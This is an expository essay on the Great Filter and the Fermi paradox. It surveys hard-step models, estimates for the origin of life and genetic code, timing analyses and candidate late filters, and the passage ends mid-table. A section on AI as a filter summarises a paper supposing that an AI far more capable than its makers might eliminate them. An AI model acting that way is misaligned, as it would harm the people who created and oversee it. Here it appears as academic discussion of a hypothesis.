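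In 2025, Attwater and colleagues showed that cycles of freezing, thawing and changing acidity allow a ribozyme to copy RNA exponentially. Gianni and colleagues found that QT45 can copy both strands of a simple test sequence in one container under such cycles. Also in 2025, Singh and colleagues showed that one of the reactions translation needs, the attachment of amino acids to RNA, can happen spontaneously under conditions meant to resemble those on the early Earth. *Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome* (2026) concludes from QT45 that RNA copiers may be "far more probable than previously estimated".

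That conclusion is reasonable for the search through possible sequences, but the supply of RNA in nature is a separate problem. Gianni and colleagues suggest that 45 letters is close to the length that chains may reach without ribozymes or proteins. Totani reviewed earlier experiments and found that reports of chains with 40 or more letters had not proved reproducible, and that only chains of up to about ten letters were well established. A pond would also have to supply the right short pieces in a chemically active form, at high enough concentrations, and without too many interfering molecules.

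The units of RNA also come in two mirror-image forms and can link in two ways. If both were random, an exact, correctly linked chain of 45 letters would be about 10^27 times rarer. Higgs argues that copying would have removed these differences before ribozymes appeared, because strands of mixed form are poor templates. Simulations support this for the mirror-image forms, but Higgs says experiments still have to confirm it.

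Laboratory work therefore shows that natural chemistry could contain a much easier route than random assembly of a long molecule. Like the studies that Lane cites, it does not show how often a planet takes that route. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* similarly notes that systems like QT45 may be far from open-ended evolution, but that researchers can now investigate how common small copiers are and which conditions allow them to improve.

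### Complex cells

Even if life begins easily, it could fail to get past a later step. One candidate is the origin of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and other internal compartments. All animals, plants and fungi are made of these cells, and all known eukaryotes descend from a common ancestor. Biologists trace their origin to a partnership in which one microbe came to live inside another.

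*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* lists the five most popular candidates for a highly improbable step: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. It also describes a reassessment by Mills and colleagues, who argue that none of the five has to be intrinsically improbable. In their account, changes in Earth's environment determined when humans could appear, and events that seem to have happened only once have other explanations.

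One surviving lineage is not enough to estimate the probability of the partnership that produced the first eukaryotic cell. The partnership may have been a rare accident, or others may have formed and died out. For RNA, researchers can count the letters in a working molecule and estimate what fraction of random sequences would do the same job. They can't do this for the first eukaryotic cell, because nobody knows how many changes had to happen together or how many similar partnerships failed.

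If every habitable planet had simple life, the probability of passing this step would have to be around 10^-22 for the step alone to explain the silence of the observable universe. Published estimates of the fraction of life-bearing planets that develop intelligence are far higher, ranging from 0.001 to 1 in the collection used by Sandberg and colleagues. But these are earlier authors' guesses, so they do not rule out a much smaller value.

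### The two coding thresholds

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, by Prokopenko and colleagues, proposes that the hardest steps were the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. The paper calls these "coding thresholds". Each requires three things to develop together: a set of symbols, something that interprets them, and a loop in which the symbols help to produce or maintain the interpreter.

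The genetic code shows why a single step might be difficult. Genes specify proteins through a code, but the machinery that reads the code includes proteins that the genes specify. The coded description has to produce its interpreter, and the interpreter has to keep the description in existence. A change to either one can break this loop. Language has a similar structure on this account, because words need shared rules of interpretation, and people use language to pass on those rules.

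They use game theory to argue that such a system may have to pass through a saddle point. On a saddle-shaped surface, a ball rolling down from the front or back heads toward the middle, but a slight push to either side makes it roll off. Similarly, evolution might draw a population toward a shared code while small errors or selfish strategies drive it away. Many populations could then approach the threshold without crossing it.

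This is a conjecture about why the steps are hard, and a saddle point alone does not determine a pass probability. The probability also depends on how many populations approach the threshold, how close they get and how large the disturbances are. As with eukaryotic cells, nobody has measured these quantities.

Koonin's figure of 10^-1018 covers much the same step as the first threshold, but it applies only if copying and translation arose together by chance. Prokopenko and colleagues describe earlier stages that could lead up to this step, such as more accurate copying, better catalysts and the exchange of useful molecules between primitive cells. *Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome* proposes a route in which only the abilities to copy RNA and to modify the end of an RNA chain have to appear before natural selection takes over. Laboratory-made ribozymes can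 already do versions of both. If that route is right, the step is far less improbable than Koonin's figure suggests.

Sandberg and colleagues leave open whether life usually gets that far. RNA-based life elsewhere might persist without ever evolving translation, or life might use another genetic system that makes complex organisms easier or harder to evolve. For symbolic language, there is only one known case and no equivalent of the RNA experiments, so even a rough estimate of its pass probability would be a guess.

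## One nearly impossible step or several hard ones

To explain the silence of the observable universe, the filter has to stop all but about one planet in 10^22. A single step with a pass probability of 10^-22 would be enough, and so would Hanson's eleven steps that each let through one planet in a hundred on average. The sky would look the same either way, but the difference matters when searching for the filter. If one step accounts for nearly all of the filter, proving that step easy would leave the silence almost entirely unexplained. If eleven steps contribute equally, proving one easy would only require the other ten to each let through one planet in 160 instead of one in 100.

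### How the difficulty could be divided

We can measure a step's difficulty in orders of magnitude. A step with a one in a hundred chance of being passed has a difficulty of 2, and a step with a one in a million chance has a difficulty of 6. Difficulties add because the probabilities multiply, so the difficulties of the eleven steps must total 22. The most likely way to reach that total depends on how common steps of each difficulty are.

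Suppose difficulties follow an exponential distribution, so that steps become rarer by the same factor with each extra order of magnitude of difficulty. Two steps with difficulties of 21 and 1 are then as likely as two with difficulties of 11 each. If eleven steps total 22 orders of magnitude, every division of that total is equally likely, as if someone cut a stick 22 units long at ten random points. On average, the hardest step accounts for 27 percent of the total, or about 6 orders of magnitude. The next two average about 4 and 3, and the easiest averages 0.2, which is a pass probability of about two in three. A single step makes up more than half of the total only about 1 percent of the time.

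With a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme difficulties are still rare, but much less so. If doubling the difficulty makes a step only four times rarer, two steps with difficulties of 21 and 1 are 33 times as likely as two steps with difficulties of 11 each. When most steps are easy but the total difficulty is large, one step usually accounts for most of it. Similarly, if two people chosen at random have a billion dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

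Nobody knows which distribution is right, and it may differ between steps. Simple multicellular life has evolved dozens of times on Earth, so that step probably contributes very little to the filter. For the origin of life, Sandberg and colleagues allowed 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty. If one step could have a difficulty anywhere from 0 to 200 and the others are probably below 5, that step is the most likely to account for most of the total. An uneven division is therefore more plausible than an even one, but only if such a wide range for the origin of life is reasonable.

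### One-off steps and trial-and-error steps

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson distinguishes two kinds of step. A "discrete" step has to succeed within a short time, and failure is permanent. For example, a planet either forms at a suitable distance from a suitable star or it doesn't. In a trial-and-error step, failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. The search for a working RNA copier could be like this.

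If the expected wait for a trial-and-error step is much longer than the time available, the probability of passing it is roughly the time available divided by the expected wait. Earth will probably have been habitable for complex life and its ancestors for about 5.5 billion years in total. For one step to have a pass probability of 10^-22 in that time, its expected wait would have to be about 5 × 10^31 years.

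About nine of Hanson's eleven steps are trial-and-error steps in biology. The other two, getting the right kind of planet and humanity avoiding self-destruction, are discrete. He proposes a 1 percent chance of passing each discrete step and an expected wait of about 30 billion years for each biological step, a hundred times the 0.3 billion years he estimates a typical hard step took on Earth.

These waits are too short to produce the filter he wants, because all nine steps share the same 5.5 billion years and any of them can use time that the others leave over. The chance that n hard steps all happen in order within a time W is approximately

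W^n ÷ (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

- τ₁ to τₙ are the expected waits for the individual steps.
- n! is 1 × 2 × … × n, the number of possible orders, of which only one is right.

Nine waits of 30 billion years each give a chance of about 6 × 10^-13. Hanson needs 10^-18 from these steps, which would require the waits to average about 130 billion years. Only the product of the waits matters in the formula, so making one step a million times harder and another a million times easier leaves the total chance unchanged, as long as both remain hard.

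### Five locks in one hour

Carter introduced the hard-step model in 1983 to explain why humanity appeared so late in Earth's habitable lifetime. In the model, intelligent life requires several hard steps in a fixed order. Each step has a constant chance of happening per year, and the expected wait for it is much longer than the planet stays habitable.

Hanson illustrates a surprising consequence with locks. You have one hour to open five locks in sequence by trial and error. The first lock has one dial, the second has two, and so on up to five. Each dial has ten numbers, so each lock is ten times harder than the one before. You would open all five in only about one of every 10,000 such hours. The table shows how long each lock takes on average when you succeed.

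| Dials | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

On average, another 0.24 hours remain at the end. The easy locks take about their usual time, but the hardest takes no longer than the one ten times easier, because the chance of opening a very hard lock is practically the same in every minute of the hour. Adding a dial makes success ten times less likely in each of those minutes, so successes are rarer but happen at the same times as before. Even a lock with 22 dials would take about 0.24 hours in the attempts that succeeded.

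On Earth, every step happened in time. If a step took a billion years here, its expected wait could be 50 billion years or 10^30 years, and the fossils would have the same dates. Dates can provide evidence that a step was easy if it happened quickly enough, but they can't distinguish a hard step from a nearly impossible one.

### How many hard steps there were

The dates provide some evidence about how many hard steps there were, but little about how hard they were. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) write in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, with about as much time left after the last step as between steps. Four hard steps, for example, would fall on average one fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through the habitable period.

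Carter thought Earth would stay habitable for several billion more years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the estimated time remaining for complex life to about a billion years, so estimates of the number of steps rose. Andrew Watson found that four fitted best, Carter later suggested five or six, and Hanson estimated seven to nine from the fossil record.

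The remaining time is weak evidence, however. The table assumes a habitable period of 5.5 billion years.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance that at least 1 billion years are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 9% |

A billion years fits five steps well, but it does not rule out any row.

### Estimating how long the steps should take

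Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead asked how hard four chosen steps were: the origins of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For their main calculation, they dated the first three to 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence to roughly the present. They assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for complex life for another billion years.

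The calculation has three parts:

1. Each step gets a log-uniform prior for its expected wait, from about five minutes, the time in which fast bacteria divide, to 10^19 years.
2. For each combination of waits, the model gives the probability of the dates found on Earth.
3. The team divides that probability by the chance that all the steps would happen in time, since nobody would exist to study the dates on a planet where they did not.

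Because of the last part, extremely long waits fit the dates about as well as moderately long ones. The longer waits make success much rarer, but the planets that succeed have similar histories in both cases. The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing all the steps. The first figure in each cell is the probability before considering the dates, and the second is the probability afterward.

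| Steps included | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 10^-12 | Chance above 10^-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotic cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| All four | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

With all four steps, the chance per planet has an 89 percent probability of being below 10^-24. That threshold is close to Frank and Sullivan's "pessimism line". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer their result partly to answer the suggestion that such low values are unreasonable.

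The dates are good evidence against the view that every step usually happens quickly. But the probability given to extremely long waits depends mainly on the prior's upper limit of 10^19 years, which the team admits is arbitrary. They calculated that this limit would have to be as low as about 63 billion years with two steps, 16 billion with three or 10 billion with four to give an even chance that more than one Earth-like planet in a hundred develops intelligence. They consider such limits unrealistically low. Nobody has shown that the steps can't take longer, or that any of them takes anything like 10^19 years.

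The result also weakens if the dates are uncertain. For the origins of life and eukaryotic cells alone, with fixed dates, there is a 4 percent probability that the chance per planet is above one in a hundred, and a 27 percent probability that it is above 10^-12. If life took anywhere from 0 to 900 million years to begin and eukaryotic cells took another 800 to 2,800 million, these figures rise to 16 and 54 percent.

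Better dates alone are unlikely to settle the question. Even eukaryotic fossils three billion years old would not rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years. Evidence that the same step happened a second time, independently, would be far more informative, because it would make extremely long expected waits very unlikely.

Red dwarfs can shine for about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the extra time would, in the model, make life on them between 10^4 and 10^10 times as likely to complete all the steps. Assuming that our situation is typical of intelligent life, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs much less suitable for complex life.

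### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, which many people take as evidence that it begins easily. That evidence is weaker if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, because then only planets where life starts early will have anyone to notice when it started. Kipping (2025) gives an example in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. If evolution always took 3.7 billion years to produce beings like us and Earth will be habitable for another 0.9 billion, life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for us to exist, so an early start would be much less surprising.

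In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from how early life began on Earth that the chance of life arising on a similar planet was probably above 13 percent. Brewer disagreed in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), arguing that the early start is some evidence that life is common but does not rule out life having arisen only once in the universe. Lineweaver and Davis's result depended heavily on a prior that favored high rates. In 2012, David Spiegel and Edwin Turner also found that the choice of prior largely determined the answer. They tried three priors, including a log-uniform one, and assumed in turn that intelligence needs at least 1, 2 or 3.1 billion years to evolve.

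Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain why the evidence has so little force against very low rates. In their simplified model, the probability of finding that life began at time t is proportional to

λe^(−λt) ÷ (1 − e^(−λW))

Here λ is the average number of origins of life per billion years on a habitable planet, and W is the time within which life must have begun. As λ gets very small, the expression levels off instead of falling to zero. If life began after 0.5 billion years and W is 4.5 billion, the time from Earth's formation to the present, the best-fitting rate is only 3.3 times as likely as an arbitrarily low one. If W is 10 billion years, roughly the lifetime of the Sun, the ratio is 7.4. Brewer and colleagues show that both choices of W can be valid. The longer period applies when the present date also counts as evidence.

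Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoided the choice of a prior over rates by comparing only two extremes: life that begins very quickly and life that begins very slowly. Kipping also treated the time needed for intelligence as unknown. For sufficiently early evidence of life, the data favor a fast origin by at least

T ÷ (2t)

T is the total time for which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the earliest evidence of life. The 2020 analysis found a ratio of 2.8 for the oldest undisputed microfossils and 8.7 for carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old crystal, though that carbon may not have come from life. It also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted.

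In 2024, Moody and colleagues estimated that the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, lived 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after Earth had oceans. They compared genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived, and used fossils and chemical traces to calibrate the rate of genetic change. Life must have begun earlier than this ancestor. Using the 4.2-billion-year date, Kipping calculates odds of 13 to 1 in favor of a fast origin, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The uncertainty in the date gives a range of roughly 10 to 1 to 18 to 1.

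These odds also depend on how many hard steps followed the origin of life. Kipping treats everything between the first life and intelligence as one process, so the 2 in the formula stands for two slow steps, life and intelligence. With n hard steps, including the origin of life, the odds become T ÷ (nt) by the same reasoning. They fall to about 5 to 1 with five hard steps and 3 to 1 with nine. When many hard steps have to follow, life must start early for any observers to appear, so its early start is weaker evidence that it starts easily.

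The result also depends on the starting odds. If fast and slow origins seemed equally likely beforehand, odds of 13 to 1 in favor of a fast origin leave a 7 percent probability for a slow one. Someone who gave a slow origin a 95 percent probability beforehand would still give it 59 percent.

### What a fast origin would not rule out

If life begins quickly under conditions like Earth's, its origin on such planets cannot be the nearly impossible step, though Kipping notes that those conditions might be extremely rare. A fast origin would not make later steps easy. If life began on every habitable planet, the later steps would have to account for all 22 orders of magnitude of the filter.

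An early date might not even show that life began easily. If life could begin only under conditions that lasted for Earth's first 200 million years, it would have begun early on every inhabited planet like Earth, however rare inhabited ones were.

Catastrophes could have a similar effect. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall simulated six hard steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. In one version, disasters struck on average 100 times per habitable lifetime and could wipe out life that had not yet passed the third step. On the rare planets where all six steps happened, the first three came close together near the beginning, because life had to complete them before the next disaster. Several nearly impossible steps could therefore look like a single quick, easy step. This is only a possibility, since nobody knows whether early life on Earth faced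 disasters so often.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that evidence of life within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to conclude that life's origin is not extremely rare. The date of the last universal common ancestor is still much later than that.

### Windows that open one after another

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates, from the origin of life to humans. The timing of these steps fits Carter's model quite well. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But they propose that each step could not happen until Earth's environment allowed it.

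Oxygen is their main example. The early atmosphere contained almost none, and photosynthesis took a very long time to raise it to modern levels.

| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When Earth reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4 percent | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59 percent | Reliably since about 0.4 billion years ago |
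| Industry that uses fire | About 88 percent | Around the same time |

On this view, humanity did not arrive especially late. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in about a billion years, we appeared about 29 percent of the way through it, and the coincidence that Carter wanted to explain largely disappears. But this timing doesn't show that intelligence was easy. If a single hard step happens within its window, it has about a 29 percent chance of happening that early.

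### Why a step might seem unique

The other main reason to think these steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. But Mills and colleagues describe several ways a fairly likely step could leave only one surviving example.

Evidence of other origins may have disappeared. A study by Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations tend to be older than repeated ones, as we would expect if extinction had erased the other cases. Plants and algae, for example, inherited their light-harvesting structures from bacteria that came to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago. This seemed to have happened only once, until biologists recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, only about 100 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would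 probably never have learned of this second origin.

The first lineage to take a step can also prevent others from taking it, either by filling the available niches or by changing the environment so that the step can't happen again. For instance, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Humans may have driven intelligent relatives, such as Neanderthals, to extinction.

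These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of improbability, but they do not show that the steps were likely. *Paulinella* shows that one apparently unique event happened again, but there is no comparable second case for the origin of life or the first eukaryotic cell. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, and they note that other researchers have called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes drove all their near relatives to extinction.

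### Whether oxygen can replace hard steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested an explanation based on oxygen. In one version of their model, vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. This made short expected waits more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability stayed on combinations of waits that give less than a 10^-12 chance of intelligence. This result counts against the claim that oxygen alone makes intelligence likely, but the figure again depends on a prior that allows waits of up to 10^19 years.

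Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add that an alternative to hard steps has to explain several long delays, including the one before eukaryotic cells. They were arguing against the idea that bursts of radiation from space repeatedly set life back. Such bursts would mostly harm life on land and in shallow water, so they cannot easily explain slow progress in the oceans. Mills and colleagues explain the delays better because they propose separate environmental requirements for different steps. If eukaryotic cells could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, only a few hundred million years of the delay before them remain unexplained. They suggest that photosynthesis required cooler seas or more land and fresh water, but the evidence for these requirements is less clear.

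Another reply is that some steps are hard because of what they require, regardless of when they happened. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* points out that neither Hanson's nine steps nor the five candidates explicitly include the origin of the genetic code or of symbolic language. Carter's two suggestions in 1983 were the genetic code and the final advance in brain development. An environmental window could explain when the genetic code appeared, but it would not make it any easier for the code and the machinery that reads it to develop together.

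The rise of oxygen could itself be improbable. Mills and colleagues think it may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis began, but concede that nobody knows. On planets with a different size, composition or orbit, oxygen might rise too slowly or never. The hard steps would then be geological instead of biological, or the filter would lie in a planet's starting conditions. Those conditions are a discrete step in Hanson's sense.

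Future telescopes could test these possibilities by looking for oxygen on many Earth-like planets. If oxygen is common on older ones, neither the origin of life nor the rise of oxygen can be a strong filter on such planets. If life seems common but oxygen is rare, photosynthesis or the geological changes that allow oxygen to build up would be better candidates for the filter.

Mills and colleagues say that the great filter depends on the hard-step model, but Hanson's main argument starts from the absence of visible civilizations, not from the dates of fossils. If they are right that Earth-like planets probably produce civilizations like ours, and such planets are common, then p is not small. Nearly all of the filter would then have to be in q, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to become visible.

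## Filters that may lie ahead of humanity

A late filter is the part of the great filter that comes after humanity's present stage. Civilizations might destroy themselves, die out slowly or permanently ban travel to the stars. A large number of planets causes the most trouble for explanations based on self-destruction, because they require that many civilizations like ours have existed and that practically all of them destroyed themselves. An explanation in which life hardly ever begins doesn't require any later failures.

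### How many civilizations have to fail

Suppose one habitable planet in a billion reaches our stage. By Frank and Sullivan's counts, the Milky Way then produces about 60 civilizations like ours. If a late filter such as self-destruction stops 99 percent of them, the expected number of visible civilizations is 0.6, and the chance that none are visible is 55 percent. Self-destruction can therefore explain an empty galaxy fairly easily. But the observable universe would have about 4 × 10^12 civilizations like ours, and the same filter would leave 4 × 10^10 visible ones. For an even chance that none are visible in the universe, only about one civilization in six trillion could get through the filter.

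The table shows how this requirement depends on the chance that a habitable planet reaches our stage, assuming that we would have noticed any visible civilization.

| Chance of reaching our stage | Civilizations like ours in the observable universe | Pass probability that makes silence an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 4 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
| 10^-9 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^-13 |
| 10^-15 | 4 × 10^6 | 1.7 × 10^-7 |
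| 10^-20 | 40 | 1.7 percent |

A late filter that stops 98 percent of civilizations is enough to explain why we see no others only if earlier steps have made civilizations extremely rare. Sandberg and colleagues think the filter probably lies mostly in the past.

A tiny probability of passing is also harder to explain for a civilization's survival than for the origin of life. A chemical step can be that improbable because many parts have to come together at once. An existing civilization has many possible futures, and nearly all of them would have to end in failure for survival to be that improbable.

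### Accidents and shared causes

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, argues that a candidate for the great filter must be able to destroy virtually all advanced civilizations, so a serious danger to humanity does not necessarily qualify. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes strike at random, so some civilizations would escape and could expand. If each of the 4 × 10^12 civilizations in the example had an independent 99.9 percent chance of dying in an accident, about four billion would survive. Lane adds that a technological civilization could probably prevent or survive most natural disasters. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in space, may be the closest known thing to a great filter, but they would have to reach nearly every inhabited planet in time.

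A collapse that allows recovery doesn't count as a great filter either. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and Bostrom points out that a civilization on one of them could have collapsed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

A shared cause is a more promising explanation because the failures are no longer independent. Bostrom suggests a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that such a technology is possible, and that if it is, it would destroy every civilization before any could expand. The chance of silence is then at least one in ten, however many civilizations there are.

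A filter ahead of humanity would have to destroy every civilization that reached it. If one in a million learned to expand first, or recognized the danger in time, there would still be four million visible civilizations in the example. A weapon is a weak candidate because different societies would handle it differently. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet without warning would leave less room for caution, but nobody knows of one that would do this.

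### Risks that return every year

Accidents can be much more effective if the risk returns every year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a civilization in which several people or groups could each end it. The chance that the civilization survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

- E is the number of people or groups with the means to end the civilization.
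- P is the chance per year that any one of them does so.

If E people have the means to destroy their civilization and each has a probability P of using them in a given year, the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. With a million such people and a one in a billion chance each per year, the median is about 700 years. The number of surviving civilizations halves every 700 years, so after 80 halvings, or 56,000 years, only about one in 10^24 is left. A modest yearly risk can therefore add up to a filter of the required strength.

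Sotos thinks biotechnology could endanger all civilizations. Any intelligent species that evolved would want to cure its genetic diseases, and knowing how to cure a disease can also help someone cause one. About 180,000 people published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which gives a rough idea of how many could one day have the skills to cause a disease. Defenses might not end the danger, since each new kind of attack could need a new defense.

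The calculation assumes that all civilizations face the same risk. If one in a thousand had a yearly risk a hundred times lower, 57 percent of these safer civilizations would still exist after 56,000 years, or about two billion in the example with 4 × 10^12 civilizations.

Civilizations must also fail before they expand. At a median survival time of 700 years, a civilization that needed 1,000 years to launch self-copying probes would have a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. For an even chance of silence in the example, the median would have to be about 24 years. Sotos expects advanced biotechnology to appear before large-scale interstellar travel, which is plausible, but the gap between the two would have to be dozens of times longer than the median survival time. Survivors would also have to be unable to rebuild, whereas in Sotos's model a civilization only has to stop communicating.

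### War, ecological collapse and falling populations

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids a devastating nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even this would account for only six of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude. To act as a filter, a war would probably have to come before a civilization spread across its planetary system, and an ecological collapse before it could live without its original biology, for example as machines.

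War, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse could kill enormous numbers of people and ruin the economy, but Lane thinks that ending all intelligent life would take an exceptional series of catastrophes. If the survivors could eventually recover, such disasters would only delay expansion.

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes a slower path to extinction, in which prosperous civilizations stop having enough children. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Dougan projects that fertility will eventually level off at about 1.35, which would shrink the population tenfold roughly every 150 years, to ten million around 2550 and 10,000 around 3000. If fertility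 settled at 0.6 instead, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434.

Dougan argues that the same thing could happen to any species that meets four conditions:

- It is at the top of its food chain, so it does not need many offspring to make up for losses to predators.
- Its technology reduces infant mortality.
- It learns to control reproduction.
- It becomes comfortable enough to put other things ahead of having children.

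These conditions are general enough to make depopulation a shared cause. But the decline would have to include every group in every civilization and continue for centuries. A group of ten million people that grew by 1 percent a year would number ten billion in about 700 years, and both genetic and cultural selection favor such groups. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend, but national averages over a few generations can't show that every growing minority will disappear. Dougan also considers whether a population might recover after living standards fall, but sees no evidence for this and expects machines to keep living standards stable.

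Those machines could also expand after their makers died out. Dougan thinks they would stop working because machines will never become conscious, and argues that if they could become conscious, we would see them colonizing the universe. This inference works only if many civilizations have built advanced machines, which the silence does not show. A self-copying machine also would not need to be conscious to spread. *The Great Filter* makes a similar point about crabgrass, which spreads without any purpose.

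### Artificial intelligence as a filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that artificial intelligence (AI) ends technological civilizations within about 100 to 200 years, before they are established on more than one planet. Rival groups might use AI in weapons and start a war that escalates beyond anyone's intentions, or an AI far more capable than its makers might eliminate them. Using optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, Garrett finds that only one or two civilizations would be communicating in the Galaxy at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

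The absence of settlers is harder to explain. Garrett's figures imply one new civilization every hundred years, or about 100 million over the Galaxy's ten billion years. If even one in a million had expanded, about a hundred would have done so. Garrett gives reasons to think that AI is dangerous for any civilization, but not that it would stop all 100 million from expanding.

Lane objects that an AI which drove its makers to extinction would replace them. The new machine civilization would also seek resources, so the puzzle of why nobody has expanded would remain. Garrett grants that such a civilization would be especially well adapted to space. AI can therefore be a late filter only if the machines also perish or never expand visibly. A war that destroyed both the machines and their makers would qualify, but like any other war proposed as a filter, it would have to end civilizations reliably.

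*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* partly answers Lane by arguing that machines could spread without being visible from a distance. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometer of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years.

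However, the paper argues that even a single old, quiet machine civilization within reach would probably have left artifacts in or near the Solar System, so it does not conclude that such civilizations are common. Some civilizations may see no reason to expand, but others would send probes to preserve life or knowledge, since this would take so few resources. The paper therefore places the filter before civilizations can maintain automated industry in space. Quiet expansion also answers Lane only if practically every machine civilization stays quiet.

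### Why finding life could be bad news

Hanson (2010) calculates in *Beware future filters* that even if only 10 percent of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is still to come, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of starting a visible expansion. For a filter of 22 orders of magnitude, 10 percent is 2.2 orders, which gives a chance of about one in 160.

Hanson and Bostrom argue that finding extraterrestrial life would be bad news. We see no sign of other civilizations, so evidence that life is more likely to reach our stage is also evidence that it is less likely to go on from there to a stage we could detect. If life had begun independently on Mars, two origins in one planetary system would suggest that life had begun millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life could then no longer be the main obstacle, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Bostrom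 would find complex fossils more worrying than bacteria, because they would show that more of the steps behind us were easy.

For example, suppose you think the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, in later evolution or ahead of us. If finding bacteria that arose independently on Mars ruled out the origin of life as the filter, the chance that the filter is ahead would rise from one third to one half. Vertebrate fossils would also rule out much of later evolution and raise the chance further.

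*The Great Filter* adds that even two separate origins of life would be weaker evidence that life arises easily if Earth and Mars had once shared some unusual environment. It treats radio signals from another civilization as bad news, and signals from nearby as worse, because they would suggest that civilizations at our stage are common.

The news would be bad for our chances of expanding, but not necessarily for our survival. For example, if fast interstellar travel is effectively impossible, q is tiny for every civilization, but humanity could still last a long time around the Sun.

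### A test with three priors

Verendel and Häggström tested whether the discovery of life really should lower our estimate of q. They divided p into two probabilities:

- r is the chance that a habitable planet develops simple life.
- s is the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours.

The chance that a planet produces a visible civilization is r × s × q. The calculation starts with a prior for r, s and q, which is updated on the fact that we have seen no other civilizations, and then on the imagined discovery of life on one planet. It does not count our own existence as evidence about p, a choice that some philosophers dispute.

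In one prior, r, s and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In another, they are independent and log-uniform between 10^-100 and 1, which makes very small values plausible. In the third, they are also log-uniform but exactly equal. The table gives the expected value of q under each prior when N is 10^22.

| Prior | After the silence | After also finding simple life | After also finding a civilization like ours |
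|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.038 | 0.020 | 1.3 × 10^-19 |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 7 × 10^-22 |
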